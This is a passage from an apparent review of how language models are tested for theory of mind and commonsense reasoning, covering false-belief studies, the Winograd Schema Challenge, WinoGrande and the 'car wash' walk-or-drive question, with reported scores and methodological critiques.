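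Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 in a false-belief passage. The log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10, and a positive value means the model gives the original location the higher probability. If it gives "garage" 0.10 and "fridge" 0.20 in the true-belief control, the log-odds are about −0.69. The log-odds should be positive for false-belief passages and negative for true-belief ones.

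The study distinguishes a model's accuracy from its sensitivity to the character's knowledge. A model is sensitive if its log-odds differ systematically between the two conditions, even if their sign stays the same. A model with log-odds of 2.0 in the false-belief version and 0.5 in the control would prefer "garage" both times and score 50%, but its preference would be much weaker when David had watched the move.

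After correction for the number of models tested, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive, all in the right direction. Average accuracy across all 41 was only 56.4%, though the best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. In the earlier study, 613 people each completed one passage, and about 82.7% of their answers were correct.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and the presence of instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had no detectable independent effect. Because instruction-tuned models are trained to answer questions rather than complete sentences, the researchers also gave 21 of them the test as a question. Their average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. One of the top scorers was a base model, so sensitivity to what a character knows does not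 require post-training.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether language statistics could explain people's answers. If people relied only on those statistics, a model's log-odds should predict their answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. It improved the prediction by a wide margin for all 41 models. People's answers also changed far more between the two conditions than any model's did. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* suggests that when language statistics can't fully explain people's answers, human theory of mind may draw on something beyond exposure to language, such as non-linguistic experience or an innate capacity.

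The results were different for a second effect. People chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", regardless of what the character had seen. Most models did the same, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect comes partly from the word "thinks" itself. If writers often use "X thinks" when X is or might be mistaken, a learner can pick up the association from text. Working out what David believes may instead require representing the whole situation, including who was where and when.

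The language statistics that these models have learned can explain the effect of "thinks" and part of the effect of David's knowledge. The results do not show how much a better learner could extract from the same text, and the larger models came closer to people. But people reach their higher score after hearing or reading far less language than the models trained on, so they either learn from other sources too or learn from language much more efficiently.

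"Language statistics" here means anything a network can learn from text, which covers much more than which words tend to follow which. It would include learning to keep track of what each character had seen. The 14 sensitive models might do something like that, or they might rely on a cue such as "while David is gone", which false-belief passages must include in some form and true-belief passages lack. Trott and colleagues accept that such shortcuts are possible. Their result rules out several shortcuts based on word position, but it does not identify the procedure the models use.

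The sample does not represent the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. The largest of the 41 models were about the size of OLMo 2 32B. In an extra test, seven larger models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mixtral families were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, no better than the best of the smaller models. Trott and colleagues excluded closed models because outsiders cannot check how they were trained. The test also does not let models write out intermediate reasoning first.

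### From answering to acting

A model may answer correctly that David thinks the wine is in the garage and still fail to use this fact to predict what he will do. In SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark, Gu and colleagues tested these abilities separately with very short stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Models usually answered correctly that the shopper did not know about the mould, but they were much less reliable at predicting what the shopper would do next.

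*Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could choose actions that fitted what others believed, and found a similar weakness. Its accuracy was low whether the task involved a belief about the world or a belief about someone else's belief. The researchers took the lack of any pattern in the errors as a sign that the model was not attributing beliefs at all.

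Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested stronger models on a harder problem, in which a model has to cause a belief rather than report one. The model receives a list of goals and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers and change their properties. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception, so that she doesn't see it leave.

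The full test had 600 tasks. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs had already formed, and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| | Answered every question | Achieved every goal by acting |
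|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on the questions but was far behind GPT-5 at acting, so a question-and-answer test would have ranked these models badly for practical use. Gemini's gap between answering and acting need not come from weaker theory of mind. Acting also requires a plan that meets all the goals at once, and a model could know what Olivia would believe at every point and still get the order of the steps wrong. GPT-5 showed no such gap, and it achieved the goals in 74 tasks whose questions it failed, which suggests that a wrong answer is not a reliable sign that a model lacks the relevant ability.

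GPT-5's lead over people needs some qualification. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two easy practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, and suggest that models may depend more on verbal associations. The evidence for that is thin, because each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks and GPT-5's pass rates varied by about as much as expected from chance.

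Participants are told that characters believe only what they have directly observed. A simple program can work out beliefs under this rule by recording what each character last saw, and the test software marks the results this way. To succeed, a participant must therefore keep a separate record for each character and plan around those records. It is hard to see how a network could do this in hundreds of tasks by associating words with other words. But the test leaves out most of what makes other minds hard to understand, such as motives, doubts and the possibility that someone will refuse to go where they are sent.

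### Playing against an opponent

Economic games test theory of mind without a story. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from two such games. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking when the employer won't inspect, so the employee has to predict the employer's choice. In this study, the employer was an algorithm that adapted over 150 rounds to what the player seemed to expect of it.

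GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When the researchers told these three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 matched the human players. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so the higher payoffs are weak evidence that the instruction made the models think about their opponent. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points although its predictions were worse than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from less repetitive play.

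Earnings alone therefore can't show how a player reasons, so Sohail and colleagues also compared mathematical models of the players' choices. One assumes that players learn only which actions have earned rewards. Another assumes that they predict the opponent from the opponent's past choices, and a third that they also consider how their own moves affect the opponent. The third fitted the human players best. The researchers report signs of such reasoning in language models too, with large differences between developers and model sizes.

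The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters because language models have biases about the usual words. Players played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, which reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. Having memorized a story about a moved object would not help a player in this game. The evidence is still behavioural, because a formula that fits a player's choices may not describe the process that produced them.

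Sohail and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, and the newest models Slater and colleagues tested are also from 2025, so both studies probably underestimate what models could do by late 2026.

### What a correct answer can hide

Other recent tests have found weaknesses in models that can answer the usual question. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) gave six models conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. For instance, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, the models averaged 63.9% when asked what a speaker believed after the change and 27.7% when asked about the earlier belief.

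LLaMA 3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, scored 12.1% on the earlier beliefs. This is so far below chance that the model must have been favouring a wrong option, most likely the newer belief, which could appear among the options. The largest LLaMA model did better but still scored only 40.9%. Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency effects in human memory, but they did not test people on the same conversations. All six models were small or already old by 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

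In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list everything the characters in a story believe. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but misjudge what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

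The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 statements of belief. Models classified given statements fairly well, with accuracy of up to 85.95%. When they had to extract the beliefs from the story themselves, the best F1 score, which penalizes both omissions and false additions, was 61.63%. They had particular trouble identifying which facts each character had access to.

Some of these errors may come from the format. Few people who understand the ball story could produce a complete table of nested beliefs that matched someone else's. The reference answers also came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose after checking candidates against human annotations of 21 stories. A low extraction score could therefore reflect disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing. There is better evidence that a model can answer one question correctly while making many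 mistakes about the rest of the scene.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a model

A psychologist who gives a four-year-old a false-belief story can assume that the child has not read thousands of stories with the same plot and knows from experience that people can see through glass. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the child has thought about what the character believes. Neither assumption is safe with a language model, which may pass because it recognizes the plot or fail because it misses something obvious to a child. The same score can mean different things for a child and a model, even if the test works well for children.

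As Trott and colleagues note, critics of the false-belief task have long argued that it draws on abilities other than reasoning about mental states. Ullman considers what future successes by language models would imply for the tests psychologists use on people. If a system without theory of mind could pass them, a person's pass would be weaker evidence of theory of mind too, unless there were independent reasons to think that people solve the tasks in another way.

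Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, review many of the early successes and conclude that models can succeed on tasks designed to evaluate theory of mind in humans. This conclusion leaves open what the success consists of. Someone who holds that understanding is an ability would address this with more varied tests and better controls.

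People also disagree about what failures on altered stories show. Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh averages makes sense as a response to the claim that a model has a general ability to reason about beliefs, because a general ability should survive a change from paper to clear plastic. But the rule doesn't show that models lack this ability entirely. Nobody concludes that adults lack theory of mind, even though people failed 45% of the false-belief tasks in Slater and colleagues' experiment and gave wrong answers to about one in six of Trott and colleagues' passages.

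People's errors seem to be of a different kind from GPT-3.5's. They come from lapses of attention and overloaded memory, and in Slater and colleagues' experiment people failed more often as the number of goals grew. GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag looks more like a fixed response to a familiar story. This difference counts heavily against GPT-3.5 but less against GPT-5, which also succeeded less often with more goals, and which succeeded at tasks where repeating a familiar answer would not have worked.

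Many models' answers change systematically between a false-belief story and its control, which would not happen if the models had no ability to use what characters know. But several models had trouble with a transparent bag or a question about last week's opinion, which suggests that their ability is less reliable than an adult's. The results fit an uneven ability, weak in the models of 2023 and much stronger in the best models of 2025. They don't show whether a given model has many separate heuristics that together cover most cases, or one procedure for tracking beliefs that sometimes receives the wrong facts. Both would produce uneven scores, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell them apart.

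## The Winograd Schema Challenge and later commonsense benchmarks

A false-belief story and its true-belief control form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the one fact that should change the answer. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses such pairs to test everyday knowledge about objects and people, and Bowman lists it among the evidence that language models learn about the world. Computer programs' scores on the test rose from near chance to near human level in about three years, but two of the three researchers who developed it concluded that the higher scores did not show common sense.

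### One word that changes the answer

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed the test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that conversation rewards deception and lets a program hide its ignorance behind jokes and small talk. A Winograd schema instead asks a single question with two possible answers. The best-known schema has these two versions:

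- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first version "it" is the trophy, and in the second the suitcase. The challenge presents only one version of each schema, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the difference between the versions, such as always picking the nearest noun, is right only half the time, as with the false-belief controls.

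Clues that depend on the word that differs between a schema's two versions are harder to exclude. Levesque and colleagues rejected a schema about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. They also rejected one about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". Both vehicles can go fast, but "fast" often appears near "racecar", so a program could answer from that association alone. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. Another solution was to use two names, as in "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given". Changing "given" to "received" reverses the answer, and neither name is associated with giving.

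Levesque and colleagues described such schemas as "Google-proof", meaning that a large body of English text would probably not help much, provided that the answers were not on the web. The challenge is named after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. The choice of verb determines which group "they" refers to. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two verbs could switch the answer from one group to the other. People get it right because they know why a council might refuse a permit, and the researchers inferred that a machine would also have to use background knowledge to get such sentences right reliably.

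### From near chance to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns from sources such as children's books. Such pronouns are easier to collect than schemas. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organizers' web page, the best program got 58% right. Nobody won a prize, and the planned second round did not go ahead.

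Two years later, researchers found a simple way to use a language model. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the resulting text. In one version of this method, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = ln p("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the c")

Suppose a model gives "is too big" a probability of 0.02 after "the trophy" and 0.005 after "the suitcase". The program then answers "the trophy". For the other version of the schema, it compares the probabilities of "is too small", which should be higher after "the suitcase". In both cases the model only assigns probabilities to the next few tokens.

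The table gives results on the standard set of 273 sentences, as reported in Kocijan, Davis and colleagues' *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) and Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues' *WinoGrande* (2019). Fine-tuning means further training, here on similar pronoun problems.

| System | Year | Fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and web searches | 2018 | none | 57.1% |
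| Early neural language models | 2018 | none | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | none | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | 1,886 problems by students | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | the same 1,886 problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | about 40,000 WinoGrande problems | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | none | 88.3% |
| People | 2015, 2019 | none | 92.1%, 96.5% |

Better pretraining and more fine-tuning data both contributed to the jump. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more data, scored 11 points higher than BERT when both were fine-tuned on the same student-written problems. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the much larger WinoGrande set instead added another 7 points.

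GPT-3's result is the most relevant to next-word prediction because GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, while BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-3 had no fine-tuning on pronoun problems, but it still scored within 2 points of the best RoBERTa model.

### Why the challenge's creators were not persuaded

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others, accepts that language models have largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated. Kocijan, as a graduate student, had built one of the first systems to do much better than chance on it. The paper argues that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers had intended, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

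Kocijan and colleagues now think it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a 2011 email, predicting that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the general problem of understanding language. They conclude that he was right.

They also point out that the schemas cover little of common sense. Only one involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and the collection hardly touches on crafts such as knitting. The correct answer is always named in the text, unlike in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where the reader has to work out who "they" are. A person who knows why the trophy doesn't fit can use the same knowledge to pack a box or pour milk into a bottle, but a model that picks the right noun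 may be unable to do other tasks that need that knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues report that models which answered schemas correctly often could not select the correct explanation from a list.

This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof of general common sense, but a weaker argument that the models solved the schemas without any knowledge of sizes and containers. Much of the evidence consists of failures on other tasks, including failures by different systems, such as speech transcription, autocorrect and robots. A model could use real knowledge of containers to interpret the trophy sentence and still know nothing about knitting. To find out how the models got their answers, researchers have to look for easier methods that would have produced the same scores.

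### Easier ways to get the right answer

Some schemas are not "Google-proof", meaning that word associations can be enough to resolve them. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, separated such associative items from the rest. Kocijan and colleagues report 37 associative items among the 273 sentences, or 13.6%.

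These 37 items cannot explain the later scores, because a program that got all of them right and guessed on the other 236 would average about 57%. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa must have answered at least 88% of the others correctly. However, human annotators identified the 37, and a network might exploit associations in the others that people don't notice.

Another weakness is that the published accuracies count each sentence separately. Suppose the test includes both versions of every schema. A program that ignores the changed word scores 50% but never gets both versions right, while a program that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. GPT-2's accuracy of 70.7% could mean that it got both versions right for anywhere between 41% and 71% of schemas, depending on how often it got both wrong. For a model that scores 90%, the range is only 80% to 90%. Scoring sentences separately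 could therefore make a mediocre model look considerably better than it is, but a model that scores 90% must be changing its answer correctly in most pairs.

In a 2021 study discussed by Kocijan and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover cues in the test items and knowledge leakage from large training sets. Performance dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems. Their study concerned fine-tuned models, so it does not directly explain GPT-3's result.

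Models have also proved sensitive to changes that should make no difference. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such experiments. Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two candidates, so in the sentence about Joan and Susan, Susan would thank Joan. Other researchers changed the tense or the characters' gender, or substituted synonyms. Accuracy fell in each case, although a reader who understood the original sentence would have little trouble with the new one.

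Contamination may be the most serious problem, because the schemas have been online for more than a decade. Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of them. The sentences alone don't give the answers, but papers about the challenge often print both. If a model had memorized the answers to 58.2% of the schemas and guessed the rest, it would score about 79%, which is more than GPT-2 achieved. Levesque and colleagues made their claim on the condition that the answers were not on the web, a condition that no longer holds.

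### How WinoGrande filtered its questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande to find out whether models had acquired common sense or were exploiting patterns in the test. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, and gave them random topics so that the sentences would not be too alike. Other workers checked the results. About 53,000 questions passed, and the researchers then used an algorithm called AFLite to remove questions that were too easy for a machine:

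1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those questions.
2. They used this network to convert each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 embeddings, to predict the correct answer, and tested each classifier on the questions it had not seen.
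4. They removed up to 500 questions at a time, starting with the easiest, from those that at least 75% of the classifiers had answered correctly.
5. They repeated the last two steps until a round removed fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 were left.

This left 12,282 questions. In one removed pair, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). "Weak" matches the negative description and "strong" the positive one. A filter based on telltale single words had barely reduced such patterns. In one remaining pair, Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

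On the filtered test questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 examples, while people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words near the blank, it scored 50.0%, so those words alone were not enough to answer most questions.

The gap between RoBERTa and people is partly a product of the method. Each simple classifier acts as a probe, which can show that the correct answer is readable from RoBERTa's embedding but not how RoBERTa found it. The filter would therefore remove a question whether RoBERTa had solved it by sound inference or by a shortcut. The climbing question could be solved by either route, since it is also common sense that a weak climber would stick to the beginner wall.

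However, RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the filtered test after training on 10,234 unfiltered examples, but performed at chance after training on 9,248 filtered ones. It may have needed the easy examples in the unfiltered set to learn the task, or the patterns in those examples may still have helped on the filtered test. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Kocijan and colleagues found flaws in the filtered questions. In one question, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the reader must say who had terrible nerves. The reader can answer this by word association. They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, because the algorithm often removed only one sentence of a pair. These questions therefore lack the original design's protection against clues unrelated to the changed word. By 2021 a fine-tuned model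 had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande, and Gevers and colleagues cite 87.5% for GPT-4 given only a few examples in its prompt.

### What WinoWhat's paraphrases changed

For WinoWhat, Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the questions in WinoGrande's public validation set so that the blank came at the end. Language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best version of each, often editing it by hand. They left out 82 questions that were ungrammatical or otherwise broke the rules for Winograd schemas.

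All ten models in the main experiment did worse on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68% and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. The researchers also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they required (physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal), and Llama 2 70B did worse in all five categories. The researchers suggest that the models rely on memorization or on quirks of the original questions rather than on reasoning.

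Gevers and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that moving the blank also changed what they measured. For the original trophy sentence, their method compares the probability of "is too big" after each noun. If the sentence instead ended "the thing that is too big is the", it would compare the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves, which also depend on how common each noun is and how recently it appeared. The researchers consider the new measure a better test of whether the model has identified the right noun. Even if they are right, the drop in accuracy combines an effect of rewording with an effect of scoring. An experiment that reworded the questions but left the blank in place could separate the two.

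The study's check for memorization is more informative. The Pile, the public collection of text used to train the Pythia models, contained no complete copies of the validation questions. Pythia 12B still fell from 63% to 52%, so memorized complete copies cannot explain the drop. RedPajama, which the researchers used to check the first LLaMA models, contained 22 of the questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them. The LLaMA models did not do significantly better on those 22, although a moderate effect could go undetected with so few questions. The search also looked only for complete copies, so it would have missed reworded ones.

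Gevers and colleagues then compared 100 of the original Winograd schemas with 100 WinoGrande test questions. They expected models to have seen many of the schemas but not the WinoGrande questions, whose answers are private. Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on the schemas and from 79% to 70% on the WinoGrande questions. The larger drop on the schemas is consistent with contamination. However, with only 100 questions per sample, each score could easily be off by several points, and the drop on the WinoGrande questions must have some cause other than contamination.

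### Whether the scores predict anything else

If a benchmark measures common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that require common sense. Gevers and Daelemans tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) with 23 open-weight models from six families. Besides WinoGrande, they used three popular multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the plausible continuation of an everyday situation from four options. Physical IQA covers how objects behave and what people can do with them, and Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions. They also included a revised version of each benchmark, including WinoWhat.

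They compared the results with eight other tasks, including false-belief stories, sarcasm, indirect requests and TRIP, which requires a model to track physical changes through a series of events. The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order as the false-belief task and TRIP did, but their rankings matched those from most of the other tasks much less closely. On average, a model's rank among the 23 differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task.

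Even the successful predictions might only reflect that better models do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore controlled for each model's size, family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics, logic and science. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the correlations between the benchmarks and the eight tasks remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, the analysis could have missed a real relationship, so this is not strong evidence that the benchmarks add nothing beyond these controls.

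A separate analysis gave a more positive result. The researchers fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores, repeating this for each family. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When the formula used only model size and the control tests, R² for accuracy was about −0.28 on the false-belief task and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to as much as 0.48 and 0.45. Predictions also improved somewhat for a task about presuppositions, the assumptions built into a sentence. For three other tasks, the gains depended on how the researchers measured performance, and predictions remained poor for sarcasm and speakers' emotions.

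The benchmarks' labels were not a reliable guide to what they predicted, since overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from the same domain, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from different domains. The revised benchmarks also predicted no better than the originals. WinoGrande's correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88 and WinoWhat's was only 0.35, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. This is another reason not to assume that WinoWhat's lower scores measure common sense more accurately.

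The models in this study date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers scored them by the probabilities each model assigned to fixed answers. The results may differ for newer models that write out their reasoning before answering.

### What a high score rules out

A score of about 90% on the original schemas is strong evidence against some versions of the claim that models use only surface word statistics, such as the idea that a model picks the nearest noun or the noun that most often appears near "big". Those methods fail on most of the sentences, and the model has to change its answer when a single word changes. The main alternative explanation is that the model memorized the answers. This is less plausible for WinoGrande, because searches of training data have found few copies of its questions.

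But "statistics" can also include any regularity that a network can learn from whole sentences. Levesque and colleagues were thinking of something like counting search results, and did not foresee how much more a large network could extract from text. It might learn, for example, that when X doesn't fit in Y, "too big" goes with X and "too small" goes with Y. A network with that rule would solve the trophy schema and many others like it. Whether the rule counts as knowledge about containers or as a sophisticated pattern in language depends on what else the network can do with it, such as working out which of three boxes to use, and a two-way question about a pronoun doesn't test that.

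A high score is also weak evidence of how well a model does when the text leaves out the decisive fact. A schema names both candidates and states the relation between them, so the model only has to connect them correctly. But when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the model has to infer the unstated fact that the car must be there.

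## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted four chat assistants' answers to the car wash question. The user wanted to wash a car, the car wash was 50 metres away, and all four assistants recommended walking. Answering correctly requires no specialist knowledge, only realizing that the car has to be at the car wash.

Within days, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive". On the first run, 42 chose "walk". He then asked each model ten more times. Only five chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question through a survey platform, 71.5% chose "drive".

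This informal test, run by a company that provides access to models, also recorded the models' reasons. Two models from Perplexity chose "drive" on the first run because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. One of them, Sonar, gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. So a model may answer this question correctly for reasons unrelated to where the car is.

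IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes how sceptics took the failures as proof that the models are not intelligent, while others blamed an unclear question. Most people in the survey understood what was meant, which weakens that excuse. The IBM scientist Chris Hay attributed the failures to next-token prediction and said that a model can make such mistakes if it has not seen this kind of question before. He added that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off.

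Thinking does not always help. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) ran a version of the question 210 times on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with thinking switched on for half the runs. The model recommended walking in 194 runs. In one of these, its reasoning briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash but did not follow this up. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on, so thinking helped a little. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of similar brainteasers, also found only modest gains from extended thinking, and losses in some categories.

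### Why a correct "drive" is ambiguous

A model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash. It might also have learned that driving is the cautious recommendation whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish between these explanations. A model that had made the inference would now answer "walk", while one that had learned the cautious recommendation would still answer "drive". The gift-card question is a control, like the true-belief control in a false-belief test.

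*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that use this comparison. In each, an unstated condition, such as the car having to be there, rules out the option that looks attractive. The option that satisfies the condition, such as driving, is the constrained action. A model that accounts for the condition should choose the constrained action when the condition holds and the other action when it doesn't.

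### Changing the distance

The first experiment used seven open-weight models, four from the Qwen3 family, one Qwen3.5 and two versions of GPT-OSS. The researchers added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers computed it for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. The answer for the coffee shop should depend on the distance, but the answer for the car wash should be "drive" at every distance, so its score should stay below zero.

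Instead, both scores fell in a similar way as the distance grew. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 for the car wash, or about 130 to 1. The difference is large, but the model still strongly favoured walking to the car wash, which is the wrong answer. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

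Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Within each model, the car wash lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, with averages ranging from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. Li and colleagues conclude that the condition shifts the decision without fixing it. They found the same pattern for a petrol station and a tyre shop.

Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance. Its score still fell as the car wash got further away, and even for coffee 10 metres away it only slightly preferred walking (0.9). The researchers therefore attribute its success to a weak general preference for walking. The falling score alone is not much evidence for this, since a model that took the condition into account might also favour driving more strongly at 50 kilometres. But GPT-OSS-120B also chose "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, where models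 had to give a reason as well. The probabilities after "Final:" measure a model's immediate answer, which may differ from the answer it gives when it can write more.

The comparison with coffee also has a weakness. Only the car wash prompts mention a car, and the word "car" may itself make "drive" more probable. Some of the shift could come from that association rather than from an inference about where the car must be.

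### A broader test with 500 prompts

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models. The misleading cue might be a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a suggestive name. The unstated conditions fell into five groups:

- The object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash.
- The chosen means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
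- Some precondition fails, as when the car has a flat tyre.
- The business doesn't offer the service.
- A required step or opening time rules the option out.

The models answered an average of 84.2% of the 142 basic prompts in which a condition applied correctly. Conditions of the car wash type were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, with an average of 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other groups. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of these right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. Accuracy also varied with the strength of the cue, rising from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one across 19 scenarios that came in three versions.

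The benchmark also included rewritten prompts in which the condition no longer applied, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals. This suggests that some of their correct answers came from caution. But the rewrites changed more than the condition, including the length, which differed by about ten words on average. The researchers therefore use this benchmark only to show how widespread the failures are.

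### CORE-100 and selectivity

The third test, CORE-100, uses minimal pairs, as the Winograd schemas did, and has 100 of them. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the unstated condition, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

A language model drafted 141 candidate scenarios, and people chose the 100 used in the test. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better action in each version, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed between versions. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

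The main measure is selectivity, the rate at which a model chooses the constrained action when the condition holds minus the rate when it does not:

S = p(constrained action | condition holds) − p(constrained action | condition does not hold)

GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 92% of its answers when the condition held and 31% when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always chose the constrained action would score 1 − 1 = 0. An ordinary benchmark that included only questions where the condition held would give that model full marks.

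The last column below covers only conditions of the car wash type, for which there were 16 scenarios.

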